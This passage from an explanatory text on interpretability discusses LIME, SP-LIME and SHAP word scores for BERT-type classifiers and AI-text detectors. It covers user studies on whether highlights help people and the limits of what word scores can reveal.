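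Averaging also favours rare words. A word that occurs once with a score of 0.5 ranks above a word that scores 0.1 in each of a hundred texts. This is probably why "heartlessness" and "flippantly" top one of Ghosh's lists. Morloher and colleagues weight each average by the number of texts that contain the word to counter this. They also subtract the scores of the human article on the same headline, to separate the style of AI-written text from its topic.

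#### Choosing examples with SP-LIME

Instead of averaging, one can show a few complete explanations that together cover the important words. Ribeiro and colleagues developed SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick") to choose them. It first explains many texts with LIME and gives each word *j* an overall importance

I_j = √(|φ_1j| + |φ_2j| + … + |φ_nj|)

where φ_ij is the word's score in text *i*, or 0 if it has none. A set of texts covers a word if the word has a non-zero score in at least one of them, and the value of the set is the total importance of the words it covers. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the text that raises this value most, until it has as many as the user wants to read. Finding the best possible set would take too long for a large collection, but this step-by-step choice always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

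Suppose "slow" scores 2 and "crashes" scores 1 in the first of three reviews, "slow" scores 2 in the second, and "refund" scores 1 in the third. The importance of "slow" is √4 = 2, and that of the other two words is 1 each. SP-LIME picks the first review, which covers a total importance of 3. It then picks the third because the second adds no new words, even though the second's score of 2 is higher than the third's score of 1.

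In the newsgroup experiments, people were much better at choosing the classifier that worked on the web pages when SP-LIME selected the examples than when the examples were random. But SP-LIME counts a word as covered after one example, so if "good" supports the prediction in that example and opposes it in another text, SP-LIME may not show the second text. Comparing explanations of the same word in several contexts would reveal the difference but require more reading.

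### Do highlights help people?

The newsgroup experiments suggest that word scores can help people judge a classifier. Studies with BERT-type models are less encouraging. People in the TransSHAP survey liked LIME's display, but liking an explanation is a poor predictor of whether it helps them.

#### Predicting the classifier's output

A good explanation should make it easier to predict what the classifier will do with a new text. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested whether explanations did this for 36 computer science students and researchers. Two of the three AI-text detectors in the study were fine-tuned RoBERTa models, and the third used a language model without fine-tuning.

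Participants first saw a detector's decisions on one set of documents and tried to predict its decisions on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the decisions on the second set again. Each participant saw explanations from either LIME, SHAP or Anchor, which produces if-then rules.

| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | p-value | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
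|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |

LIME made people worse at predicting the detector's output, yet they rated it the most useful. SHAP's small gain could easily be due to chance. The study had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so practice or tiredness may have affected all three results, but neither explains why LIME did worse than the others.

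LIME's scores may have been poor. In a separate test, Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human- and AI-written documents and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a sentence of the class the detector predicted. It did in 69% of cases with SHAP and 55% with LIME, compared with 57% for random scores. They used only 1,000 altered copies per LIME explanation for the two RoBERTa detectors and 500 for the third, instead of the default 5,000. LIME also showed only ten words, whereas SHAP scored every word. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users of such detectors, but consider them useful for exploring a model or dataset.

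#### Changing the classifier's output

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to study a BERT classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then edit new reviews to make it less confident in its original prediction. Workers who had seen explanations of single predictions did no better than those who had seen none.

Arora and colleagues found that people did benefit from a different kind of explanation, the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT across many reviews. These weights may have helped because people could apply them to reviews they hadn't seen, while a local score applies only to the text it came from. However, the linear model imitates BERT less exactly on any one review.

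#### Making better decisions

Highlights can also distract people from a task they already do well. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, had online workers label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some workers saw no highlights. Others saw about 10% of each text highlighted, as either single words or whole sentences, based on scores for a BERT classifier.

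| | No highlights | Words highlighted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% correct | 80% correct | 84% correct |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% correct | 61% correct | 65% correct |

The differences were statistically significant overall on film reviews (p = 0.001) but not on Wikipedia articles (p = 0.19). Zafar and colleagues favour highlighting sentences, but its accuracy advantage over highlighting words did not reach their threshold for statistical significance on either dataset. They also report that the classifiers were almost always right on these datasets. Showing people the predicted label would therefore probably have helped them more than any highlights.

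#### Finding faults

Ribeiro and colleagues got a better result when they asked people to find a fault. They trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photos in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The study had no comparison group, and the fault was much easier to see than most faults in a text classifier. Still, explanations may help people more when they are looking for an obvious mistake than when they are trying to predict the output of a classifier that uses many weak cues.

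### What word scores cannot show

#### Layers and heads

LIME and SHAP use only the texts that go into BERT and the outputs that come back. If two classifiers give the same outputs on every altered copy of a text, their word scores will be the same, even if one detects negation in its third layer and the other in its eleventh. To find out which layer or attention head is responsible for an output, researchers have to intervene inside the model, for example by switching off a head and running the text again.

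#### Word order and overlap

LIME and SHAP remove words without reordering the rest, so their scores can't show whether word order matters. BERT may give opposite labels to "good, not bad" and "bad, not good", while a bag-of-words model must give both the same label because they contain the same words. Yet some bag-of-words model could match BERT's output on every altered copy of "good, not bad", because each copy contains a different set of words. The two models would then have identical word scores for that text, even though swapping "good" and "bad" would show that they differ.

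The same problem arises when a classifier compares two sentences. Suppose it decides that "the clerk thanked the manager" follows from "the manager thanked the clerk" because they share all their words. Its scores might highlight "clerk", "thanked" and "manager", the same words a careful reader would compare. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words. Sentence pairs that share many words but differ in meaning are a better test of whether the classifier relies on shared words.

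#### Causes in the training data

Word scores also don't show how a classifier came to rely on a word. For "Posting", counting the training posts that contained the word was enough to find out, because nearly all of them were in the atheism group. Few cases are this simple; an identity term, for example, might score highly because hateful posts mention the group more often, because annotators were too quick to label posts about the group as hateful, or because BERT learned the association before fine-tuning. These causes could all produce the same scores, but each would need a different remedy.

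#### Cues nobody looks for

People notice a shortcut most easily when the highlighted word seems out of place. "Posting" looks like odd evidence of atheism, but the strongest cues in Verma's linear model included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in any news report. A reader who saw "said" at the top of a SHAP chart might not suspect a shortcut.

Other cues don't appear in the chart at all. A detector of AI-written text could learn that human articles in its training data tend to break off in mid-sentence. Morloher and colleagues removed this cue from their test texts by ending each one at a full stop or similar mark. LIME doesn't score punctuation by default, so someone who hadn't already thought of the problem would be unlikely to find it in the explanations.

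What word scores reveal also depends on which texts are explained. When Verma trained DistilBERT on some news topics, it scored 0.9995 on held-out articles about the same topics. A developer who explained those predictions would have seen almost only correct labels, many probably supported by ordinary news words. The classifier's failure appeared only when Verma tested it on other topics.
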